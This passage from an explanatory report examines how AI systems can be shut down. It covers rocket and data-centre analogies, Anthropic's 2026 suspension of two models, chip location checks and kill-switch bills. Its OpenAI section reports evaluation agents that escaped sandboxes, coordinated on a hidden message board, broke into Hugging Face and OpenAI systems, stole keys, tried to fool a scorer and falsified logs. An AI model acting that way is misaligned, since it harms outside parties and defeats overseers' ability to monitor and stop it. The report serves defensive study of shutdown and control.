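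A rocket is also easier to shut down than an AI model. It is one object, its flight lasts minutes, and its destruction is final. Destroying a server doesn't destroy copies of the model elsewhere.

### When people stop too late or too early

An independent destruct system works only if somebody is willing to use it. On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket drifted off course immediately after launch and crashed near a village. China reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds of people died. The rocket had a destruct system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired American officer whom O'Callaghan interviewed, says China decided not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

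That explanation comes from an outsider, but the conflict it describes is plausible. The people controlling a shutdown may see its cost immediately, while the harm from waiting is still uncertain. An AI company would face a similar conflict if the system it needed to stop earned most of its revenue. Agreeing beforehand on what evidence requires a stop would reduce the temptation to wait.

In May 2017, a safety officer ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron four minutes after launch because the ground station had lost contact with the rocket. The company later traced the lost signal to a programming error in equipment on the ground. The officer had to act before the cause was known, because the rocket might also have been out of control.

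The same uncertainty affects any shutdown system that triggers when a signal is lost. If a data centre stops its servers whenever one monitoring feed fails, a software error in the monitor can halt a healthy system. A second feed from different equipment would help staff tell a broken monitor from a real emergency, but only if an attacker couldn't falsify both.

The outcome can also be a poor guide to whether a decision was right. In January 2018, a European Ariane 5 rocket flew in the wrong direction and passed over the town of Kourou in French Guiana, but still put its satellites into orbit. That result doesn't show that letting it fly was safe. Stopping can likewise be reasonable even if the alarm turns out to be false.

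### Cutting the power at OVHcloud

Shortly after midnight on 10 March 2021, a fire started in the battery and power equipment rooms of a Strasbourg data centre owned by the French cloud company OVHcloud. Two technicians and a guard were on duty. The fire detectors worked and everyone got out unhurt, but cutting the electricity took much longer.

BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the official French investigation, includes times from the fire service's log:

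| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | The fire alarm sounds |
| 00:42 | OVHcloud calls the fire service |
| 00:58 | The order goes out to cut the site's power |
| 01:13 | OVHcloud staff cut the backup supplies in the burning building |
| 01:28 | Staff cut the backup supplies in the other buildings |
| 01:50 | The electricity company cuts the grid supply |
| 02:14 | Firefighters still find current in the burning building |
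| About 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate |
| 03:28 | The log records no current anywhere on the site |

The grid supply stayed on for 52 minutes after the order, and the site wasn't safe for about an hour and a half. Firefighters had seen electric arcs in the power room and couldn't use large amounts of water until the danger had passed. The whole building was on fire by about 02:00.

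The site had no master switch that people could easily reach during a fire. The substations that supplied it were close to the burning building. The electricity company said its staff couldn't operate the substation feeding that building because it belonged to the customer. When the company's crew arrived, the fire had made the customer's equipment too dangerous to approach, so the company cut the supply remotely from a substation further away.

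The generators would start automatically when the grid supply failed, so OVHcloud's staff had to disable them first. The batteries then kept supplying current for about 20 minutes, and nobody at the scene knew exactly how long they would last. The fire service's report also criticised the lack of a general cut-off, according to a summary on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers.

Engineers had given the data centre several power sources so that the failure of one wouldn't stop the servers. This made a deliberate shutdown harder, because people had to disconnect every source. If a site has a grid connection, generators and batteries, and staff have an independent 95% chance of disconnecting each one in time, the chance of disconnecting all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. In about one emergency in seven, at least one source would still be supplying power. With a single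 switch between all three sources and the servers, staff would have only one disconnection to make, though the switch would need a backup in case it jammed.

BEA-RI concluded that a data centre should be able to disconnect itself from the grid without waiting for an outside company. It also recommended that OVHcloud write and practise emergency procedures for making the electrical equipment safe. The controls for an AI shutdown should also be somewhere staff can reach when the building is unsafe.

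The delay was one of several reasons the fire spread. The building had wooden floors, airflow openings for cooling the servers, and no automatic extinguishers. The nearest hydrant supplied too little water, and a fireboat didn't arrive until almost 03:00. A faster power cut would have let the firefighters act sooner, but it's unknown how much of the building that would have saved.

Stopping an AI system is less demanding in one respect, because an operator needs only to stop the servers, whereas the firefighters needed to know that no dangerous current remained in any cable. The servers could stop well before the site was safe to spray with water. But everyone in Strasbourg wanted the power off, and no intruder was trying to restore it. An attacker could also copy a model's weights out of a data centre in far less than 52 minutes.

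The fire in Strasbourg took some 3.6 million websites offline, including sites whose owners had no working copy elsewhere. To avoid such an outage, an AI company might run copies of its model in several data centres. If operators cut the power at one, the others would take over its work. To stop the model, operators would have to cut off every data centre before any of them could restart the others, and three organisations had struggled to disconnect the single site in Strasbourg.

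## AI systems that had to be stopped in 2026

In June and July 2026, two AI companies had to stop models they were running. Anthropic disabled two public models within about seven hours of receiving a government order. OpenAI took five and a half hours after a security alert to begin stopping agents that were breaking into its own research computers, and ten days to find and shut down one remaining version of the models involved.

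### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter containing the order. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cited a US official who confirmed that the department had sent it.

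| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 17:21 | Anthropic receives the order |
| 13 June, by 00:25 | Both models are off for all customers |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Access begins to return |

The first time comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The second is the time at which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company had disabled both models late on Friday. Anthropic spent part of the seven hours reading the letter and deciding how to comply, so the technical step may have taken much less time.

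Anthropic could act quickly because its customers don't hold copies of the models. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company can end access everywhere by refusing them. It didn't have to search for copies or cut the power to any chips.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everybody because, according to Paganini, it could not reliably identify foreign nationals in real time. An account may show a user's payment card and approximate location, but neither proves citizenship. A filter based on location would have blocked an American in Paris and admitted a French student in Boston. Checking passports by hand wasn't practical either. At one minute per passport, checking 100 million users would take about 800 people a working year, and Anthropic said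 it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions.

A company that verified nationality in advance could block only the users covered by such an order, but it would have to hold identity documents for a huge number of people in case one came. This order concerned who could use the models, so cutting off Americans went beyond what the government had asked for. Cutting off everyone would have been right if the danger had come from the models' own behaviour.

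Anthropic obeyed although it thought the order was a mistake. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which Anthropic said other companies' models could also find. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the danger justified the stop.

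Restoring access took much longer than ending it. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the limits after reviewing its security concerns. Access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers had lost the models for eighteen full days, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

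The shutdown couldn't undo anything users had already done with the models, and it would not have affected a stolen copy. The government also depended on Anthropic's willingness to obey, so the speed of the shutdown is weak evidence of how quickly a government could stop a developer that refused.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident began with ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks were especially likely to look for ways to cheat.

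*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

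This timeline combines OpenAI's technical report with its shorter public account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace a security alert to the agents and advise that the run need not stop |
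| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes a shared software service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
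| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets belonging to OpenAI |
| 19 July, 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a computer in an OpenAI research cluster |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs, links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the research model's family has stopped |
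| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another version, which staff had since found |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, two weeks before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI staff knew that agents were using the message board to move through the network, which was enough information to stop the run. They may have let it continue because a test of hacking skill can set off security alarms even when it goes as planned.

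The response on 5 July targeted the service the agents had misused. OpenAI rebuilt the service and fixed the weaknesses it had found, then restarted the evaluations two days later. Agents soon found another way out. The leaders of the response didn't know how important the message board was, although another team had noticed an agent using it in May.

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It could repair its servers and change its passwords, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, and OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were involved. A regulator with the legal power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to send the order to.

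METR found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, as the attack began to wind down, but it doesn't know why they ended. OpenAI can't have ended them to stop the attack, because it didn't link its agents to Hugging Face until eight days later.

On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. Agents made most of their gains against OpenAI's own systems during that time. Three minutes before the stops began, one agent captured the answer to the task it was supposed to solve. OpenAI doesn't say when responders realised that the alert came from an evaluation, so it isn't clear how much of the delay was spent investigating and how much was spent finding and stopping the runs.

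OpenAI is the only source for these response times. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 records of agents' work, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's account does include several embarrassing details, such as the decision on 27 June.

#### Finding everything that was running

Responders had to do more than stop the first runs. In the early hours of 20 July, they ended six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The company also moved the research models' weights to restricted storage and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

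Anthropic could close a public service to all users, but OpenAI had to find training runs, evaluations and several versions of a research model, some of which were hardly used. OpenAI is now developing a tool that can stop evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. Responders in July apparently had nothing as comprehensive.

The models that were hardest to stop had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In a later test, adding the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. A regulator would probably know less about such internal models than about a public service, which makes it harder to check that a company has stopped them all.

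Agents can also leave behind key material that other agents can use. On 13 July, agents stole a signing key from the shared software service and used it to forge an administrator's pass. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and signed themselves a new pass. Stopping every agent in the first group would not have prevented this. Staff had to stop the service from accepting the key's signatures, as with the key that Storm-0558 stole from Microsoft. Before restarting a system after an emergency stop, operators should replace every key that the agents could have read.

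### Controls that the agents can reach

By the evening of 19 July, agents had administrator rights over the cluster that supported OpenAI's sandboxes. They had taken over parts of a running evaluation and read secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. A tool of this kind had raised the alarm a few hours earlier.

An administrator can usually start and delete programs anywhere in a cluster. If the only stop control were a program in the same cluster, agents with administrator rights could delete it or restart their own jobs after a stop. With the monitoring tool's credentials, they might also be able to hide activity that would prompt someone to stop them. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents did any of this, and its responders stopped the runs.

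The company found little evidence that the agents had tried to obstruct human reviewers. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, so the incident is a poor guide to what would happen if agents with the same access tried to avoid being shut down. Some models did resist shutdown in the laboratory experiments described earlier.

A backup shutdown therefore can't depend on the model's cooperation. An operator can first ask an agent to save its work and exit, which avoids damaging files. If the agent keeps going, the operator needs an independent backup that the agent can't reach. OpenAI similarly advises companies to use several independent controls and to assume that models may attack them.

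### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new procedure makes a pause the default when staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Monitoring software checks models' written reasoning and actions for signs such as deception or attempts to get around security. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour.

Under this rule, an alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets. The actual alert came from a different kind of monitor, so this assumes the company would apply the rule to both kinds.

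The rule might not have helped on 27 June. Staff had confirmed the activity was real but didn't think it required a stop. Staff in the same position today could call an alert false because hacking is the purpose of the test. OpenAI is therefore drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation whatever the test is for, including attempts to get past security boundaries and unauthorised communication between agents. It also plans to decide who may pause a run and who may approve a restart.

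Thirty minutes is still too slow for some emergencies. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first extracted secrets from one of its servers. Copying a large model's weights out of a data centre could take less time than that.

OpenAI is working on a dead man's switch that would end an evaluation if the people paged don't respond within a short time. The company eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. Evaluations are a sensible place to start because a false alarm would only waste some computing time and delay a few results.

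An automatic shutdown also needs a reliable trigger. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company made this judgement in hindsight. The agents had also written openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and a model that wrote down less of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsifications, all small-scale, in about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Even so, an automatic shutdown would be safer with a second trigger that doesn't rely on those logs, such as a meter that detects unexpected traffic on outgoing network cables.

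### Stopping an agent by blocking its credentials

A product that blocks an agent's credentials, such as the one from Salesforce's MuleSoft division, may well work as claimed if the customer issued all the agent's credentials and outside services promptly check whether any have been revoked.

OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, but within three days agents were posting messages through the rebuilt service without logging in. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet. A product that managed only the credentials OpenAI had issued would have missed them. Hugging Face could cancel them, but it first had to discover that somebody was misusing them.

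Blocking credentials also leaves the agent running. This can be useful when investigators want to observe it, but the agent can look for another way in. A buyer could test a vendor's claim by giving a harmless agent a spare password that the product doesn't know about. If the agent can still use an outside service after the stop, the buyer needs to end the agent's process as well.

### Practising a shutdown

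OpenAI's technical report describes plans for regular automated attacks on the company's own defences, but doesn't mention practice shutdowns. Although the attacks can reveal a weak sandbox, they don't show whether staff can find every job that uses a particular model, or whether the person on duty overnight is willing to stop an expensive run.

In a simple drill, a manager could name a model without warning and ask the on-call staff to stop everything that uses it. A separate team would then look for anything the staff had missed, using records the staff don't control. The company would record how long it took to stop the first job and the last. A drill like this in July might have revealed the little-used version that OpenAI didn't shut down until the 29th.

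The government's order was an unplanned test of how quickly Anthropic could close a public service. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention training runs or internal tests of the same models, which a drill would also need to include.

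## Evidence on chip location checks and remote disablement

Anthropic and OpenAI were stopping models on computers they already controlled, but a government that wants to stop an AI system on smuggled chips has to find the chips first. Location checks could help, and they are closer to routine use than any other chip control that depends on secret keys. Nvidia's version already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but it can't switch any of them off. The company has publicly opposed building chips that outsiders could disable.

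### How a reply time limits distance

Satellite positioning is a poor way to find an AI chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through data centre walls and an attacker can fake them.

The usual alternative relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers in known places. A landmark server sends the chip a nonce over the internet, the chip signs it with its device key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit would be about 1,000 km if the signal travelled only by fibre. An enforcement agency should use the larger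 figure, because a smuggler could send part of the signal by radio, which travels at almost the full speed of light.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from it in 10 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away and the Chinese mainland is farther, so the chip can't be in either place. It could still be in Bangkok or Jakarta. A second server in another city would narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of both.

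Location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border. Few internet connections are that fast, and the chip also needs time to sign its reply. If signing takes 20 milliseconds, even a chip in the same room as the server can prove only that it is within 3,000 km. The server can't safely subtract the signing time, because a cheater might have found a way to sign faster. O’Gara and colleagues list converting reply times into distances as one of the method's technical problems.

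Critics quoted in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, object that an adversary could fool a location check based on reply time with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. These can disguise an internet address, but they only add time to the reply, so a chip in Shenzhen can use them to seem further from Kuala Lumpur but not nearer. The objection is stronger against systems that treat each delay as an exact distance and calculate a position from several of them, because well-chosen delays could shift the result. A simple rule avoids this problem. The chip passes if it replies quickly enough to a server near its approved site, and otherwise someone investigates.

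### What a stolen key does to the check

The server measures the distance to whatever holds the device key, so the check works only if that is the GPU. A smuggler who copied the key could put it on a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur and ship the GPU to Shenzhen. The computer would sign every nonce in time, and the records would falsely show that the GPU had not moved.

None of the laboratory attacks described earlier extracted this key from an H100. Researchers passed Nvidia's attestation by borrowing a genuine report from a GPU in another computer, but that wouldn't work here because the smuggled GPU would have to sign the nonce itself, and its reply would arrive late. Each GPU also has its own key, so a smuggler with a thousand GPUs would have to extract a thousand keys or steal the Nvidia keys used to certify them.

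Petrie and colleagues conclude that better physical protection for the device key would make location checks much more trustworthy. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware, so that there is no key to steal. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but it would have to be extremely accurate to work on a large fleet. If one GPU in 10,000 resembled the one being checked, a small test would probably include no lookalikes, but each GPU in a fleet of a million would have about a hundred.

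### Trials so far

Published trials are small. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) mentions a successful but rudimentary prototype on H100s. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a more detailed test on a rented cloud machine with a GPU. The test timed messages between the machine and measuring stations around the world, then checked whether those times were physically possible for the true site and for 11 false ones. It accepted the true site and rejected nine of the false ones. It could not rule out the other two, so it could not have detected a GPU moved between either of them and the true site.

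One of the 169 stations that responded reported a time that would have required a signal faster than light. Its operator had apparently registered the wrong location for it. The researchers could discard its result because it did not match the others, but such a mistake would be harder to notice in a country with only one or two landmark servers.

*BFT-PoLoc* (2024), an older system that locates ordinary internet addresses, was accurate to within 100 km across much of the area tested, which is precise enough to tell most countries apart. It was designed to work even when computers deliberately delay their replies, but it didn't involve AI chips or their keys.

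None of this tests the method against a smuggler who has the chip, plenty of time and a strong reason to cheat. The timing relies on well-understood physics, but there is doubt about the device key and about what happens when a chip doesn't reply.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Data-centre operators install it to monitor their GPUs, including power use and temperature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. The tool estimates location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers and uses the GPUs' confidential computing features. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that it can indicate a GPU's country about as accurately as other internet-based services.

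At first, customers could choose whether to use the tool, which limited its value against smuggling. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. The tool lets them prove the identity and location of their GPUs when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, audits them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Bloomberg saw this as a change from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

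The new requirement applies only to some buyers, so a smuggler who buys servers through a front company that isn't a neocloud can leave the software off. Nvidia has said how many GPUs the tool covers, but it hasn't published how often the tool misidentifies a GPU's country.

When a GPU does not report its location, the reason is hard to determine. CSIS points out that some data centres have no outside internet connection and that large operators rarely run all their chips at once. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs, 300 of them switched off for repairs or lack of work, and an employee secretly sells 20. The software would show 320 GPUs not reporting, and somebody would have to count them in person. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

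A chip's location also reveals little about how it is used. CSIS notes that a GPU in Singapore might be running jobs for an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Location checks would not detect an agent running on stolen credentials in an approved data centre.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reports that Fleet Intelligence has no kill switch or other means of disabling a GPU remotely. If it showed a GPU in the wrong country, officials would have to ask that country's government for help or cut off the owner's future supplies.

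### The argument over kill switches

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, weeks after Washington reversed a restriction on sales of the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator asked about "backdoor security risks" and cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips contained any backdoor.

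The following month, Nvidia rejected the idea more generally. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in, and that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor.

The company had a commercial reason to take this position, because Chinese customers were unlikely to buy chips that Washington could turn off, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong. CSIS compares location checks and remote disablement to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an NSA-backed encryption chip that gave the US government access to the keys. Foreign companies advertised their products as safer, and American firms lost sales. The comparison is imperfect, since Clipper exposed what people were saying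 while a location check reveals only a machine's approximate location, but buyers can't confirm what Nvidia's closed firmware does.

Supporters of tracking reply that checking a chip's location does not require the ability to disable it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, says the check would be a software update to existing chip features and would add no hardware weakness. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on the government to explore location verification.

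#### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the tracking mandates in Congress, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and co-sponsor of the main tracking bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about it.

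Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone is modest evidence. Better evidence is that Nvidia had already released software that estimates a GPU's location. The Center for AI Safety also quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible". Estimating which country a GPU is in is clearly possible if its owner cooperates. Getting a trustworthy estimate is much harder if the owner might open the chip, copy its key or keep it offline, and nobody has demonstrated that at scale.

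Cost is a weaker objection to location checks. CSIS estimates that a firmware update for rapid location checks would cost less than $1 million, and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, designing a leading GPU costs more than $500 million. Audits, legal work and staff time would add to these technical costs.

### Three functions with different risks

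Nvidia's security argument covers three functions that a chipmaker could build separately: reporting a chip's location, preventing it from running without a licence, and switching it off by remote command.

| Function | Main new risk | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting location | Attackers could find data centres or exploit the reporting software; a stolen device key could hide a moved chip | The chip keeps running, but its owner may look like a smuggler |
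| Refusing to run without a licence | Whoever controls or destroys the authorisation key can stop lawful users; a thief can license smuggled chips | The chip stops when its licence runs out |
| Obeying a remote off command | Whoever steals the command key can stop many chips at once | The chip keeps running because the command can't reach it |

The argument is strongest against a remote off command. An enemy who stole the key could stop GPUs in hospitals, banks and laboratories around the world within seconds. The command would also do little against smugglers, who can disconnect their chips.

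Someone with Nvidia's firmware-signing key could already sign an update that stops GPUs from working, but customers choose when to install an update and can try it on a few machines first. An off command that worked immediately would remove that protection. Publishing the design would answer Nvidia's complaint about secrecy, but a mistake in a published design could still let attackers in.

Licences create a slower version of the same risk. An attacker who blocked every renewal would have to keep doing so until the existing licences ran out, giving the authoriser time to respond. A foreign buyer would probably worry more about the government that holds the key, since it could withhold licences from lawful users too.

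Location reporting gives an attacker the least to exploit, because the server needs only a signed reply from the chip and doesn't need any control over it. The Center for AI Safety's claim that the check adds no new hardware weakness is therefore plausible, though the claim doesn't cover software. Critics cited by CSIS warn that any program that "calls home" gives hackers another target. Fleet Intelligence also collects more than location, including how busy the GPUs are, which a military customer might not want a foreign company to know.

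Petrie and colleagues suggest a design that would reveal less. A secure device could time its own messages to a landmark without identifying itself, then certify only that it was in a permitted area, so the owner wouldn't have to reveal even an approximate position. The owner would have to be unable to tamper with the device, and current GPUs don't meet that requirement.

If a chip's licence depends on passing a location check, a failed check can disable the chip as well as report a problem. Every error in the check could then stop a chip. If one GPU in 10,000 wrongly failed the check each day and stopped, a training run on 10,000 GPUs would lose about one GPU a day. Allowing a week of failed checks before stopping a chip would prevent most of these losses, but it would also give a smuggler an extra week to use smuggled chips.

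### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. It covers exports of advanced data-centre chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

The Act would require a "chip security mechanism" to show whether someone had diverted a chip to a forbidden country. The name suggests something inside the chip, but the definition is broader. An undated draft from the US House of Representatives includes:

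- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular certificates from an American company that it still controls all the chips;
- location checks that time a chip's replies.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Act requires only one mechanism and lets the Commerce Department choose it, so the Act could take effect without requiring any chip to sign a nonce. Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the committee's text at length, also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knew the date of an audit could borrow chips to replace missing ones, so inspectors should arrive unannounced.

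The committee's version gives the government much more time than the original did:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | Rule due in 180 days | Rule due in one year |
| Government assesses stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
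| Government requires stronger mechanisms | Must do so if it finds them appropriate | May do so, within two years of finishing the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026 on these terms, the latest date would be December 2027 for the first requirement and about December 2030 for the stronger mechanisms, though the Commerce Department could move faster. The first requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, which largely answers the industry's complaint that tracking might be infeasible.

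The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill included new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the Act as one of three export-control measures in the bill and cites Bloomberg's report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Negotiators may have changed the March deadlines.

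The defence bill also addresses remote access to AI chips, which location checks cannot prevent because a foreign customer can rent a GPU in an approved country without moving it. Shepardson and Freifeld cite a former White House official who says the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for such access.

Audits, certificates and timed replies would all show officials where chips are, but wouldn't disable them. The fear that tracking will lead to remote disablement still has some basis. CSIS says the original bill avoided mandatory kill switches and forbade features that disable a chip without due process, but the stronger mechanisms the bill told the government to study included limits on a chip's performance. Foster has said he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

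## Expert judgement and bills on who may order a shutdown

Foster's planned licensing bill would have officials decide which AI systems may run, but which officials get that power also has to be decided. Researchers have published advice on emergency shutdowns, and lawmakers in Washington and London have drafted powers to order them. These documents are good evidence of what experts think and what lawmakers intend, but they can't show how well a shutdown would work because no government has yet used the proposed powers.

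Earlier expert discussions focused on the hardware. At the August 2024 workshop that O'Gara and colleagues describe, participants considered whether engineers could build each mechanism and how someone might attack it. One group of mechanisms would report how much computing power a job used without exposing the developer's data. RAND researchers have since studied emergencies, including the worst case, in which nobody has arranged a way to stop a dangerous system.

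### Last resorts against an AI system that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a dangerous AI system that had already spread around the world. It considers an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools.

The military would create the pulse by exploding nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would send a surge of voltage through wires on the ground, which could burn out the electronics attached to them. The strongest fields would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions.

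Many of the targeted computers might survive. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the pulse's field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar shielding. Power lines are more exposed because long wires pick up more of the pulse, so people could lose the electricity they need to respond. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

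An internet shutdown would be less destructive but very difficult to organise. Vermeer thinks the most manageable target might be the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. However, many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI system that had saved the numerical addresses wouldn't need DNS.

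Signing keys offer another way to disrupt the internet. Under a security scheme called BGPSec, networks reject directions for routing traffic unless they carry a valid signature. Five regional registries issue the certificates behind those signatures, so whoever controlled the registries' keys could make many routes invalid. But this would affect only networks that check the signatures. In a small 2022 survey of organisations interested in routing security, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version of BGPSec.

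Disconnecting the cables by hand would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would still carry some. Whichever method governments used, they would then have to find and delete every copy of the AI system without the internet to coordinate the work.

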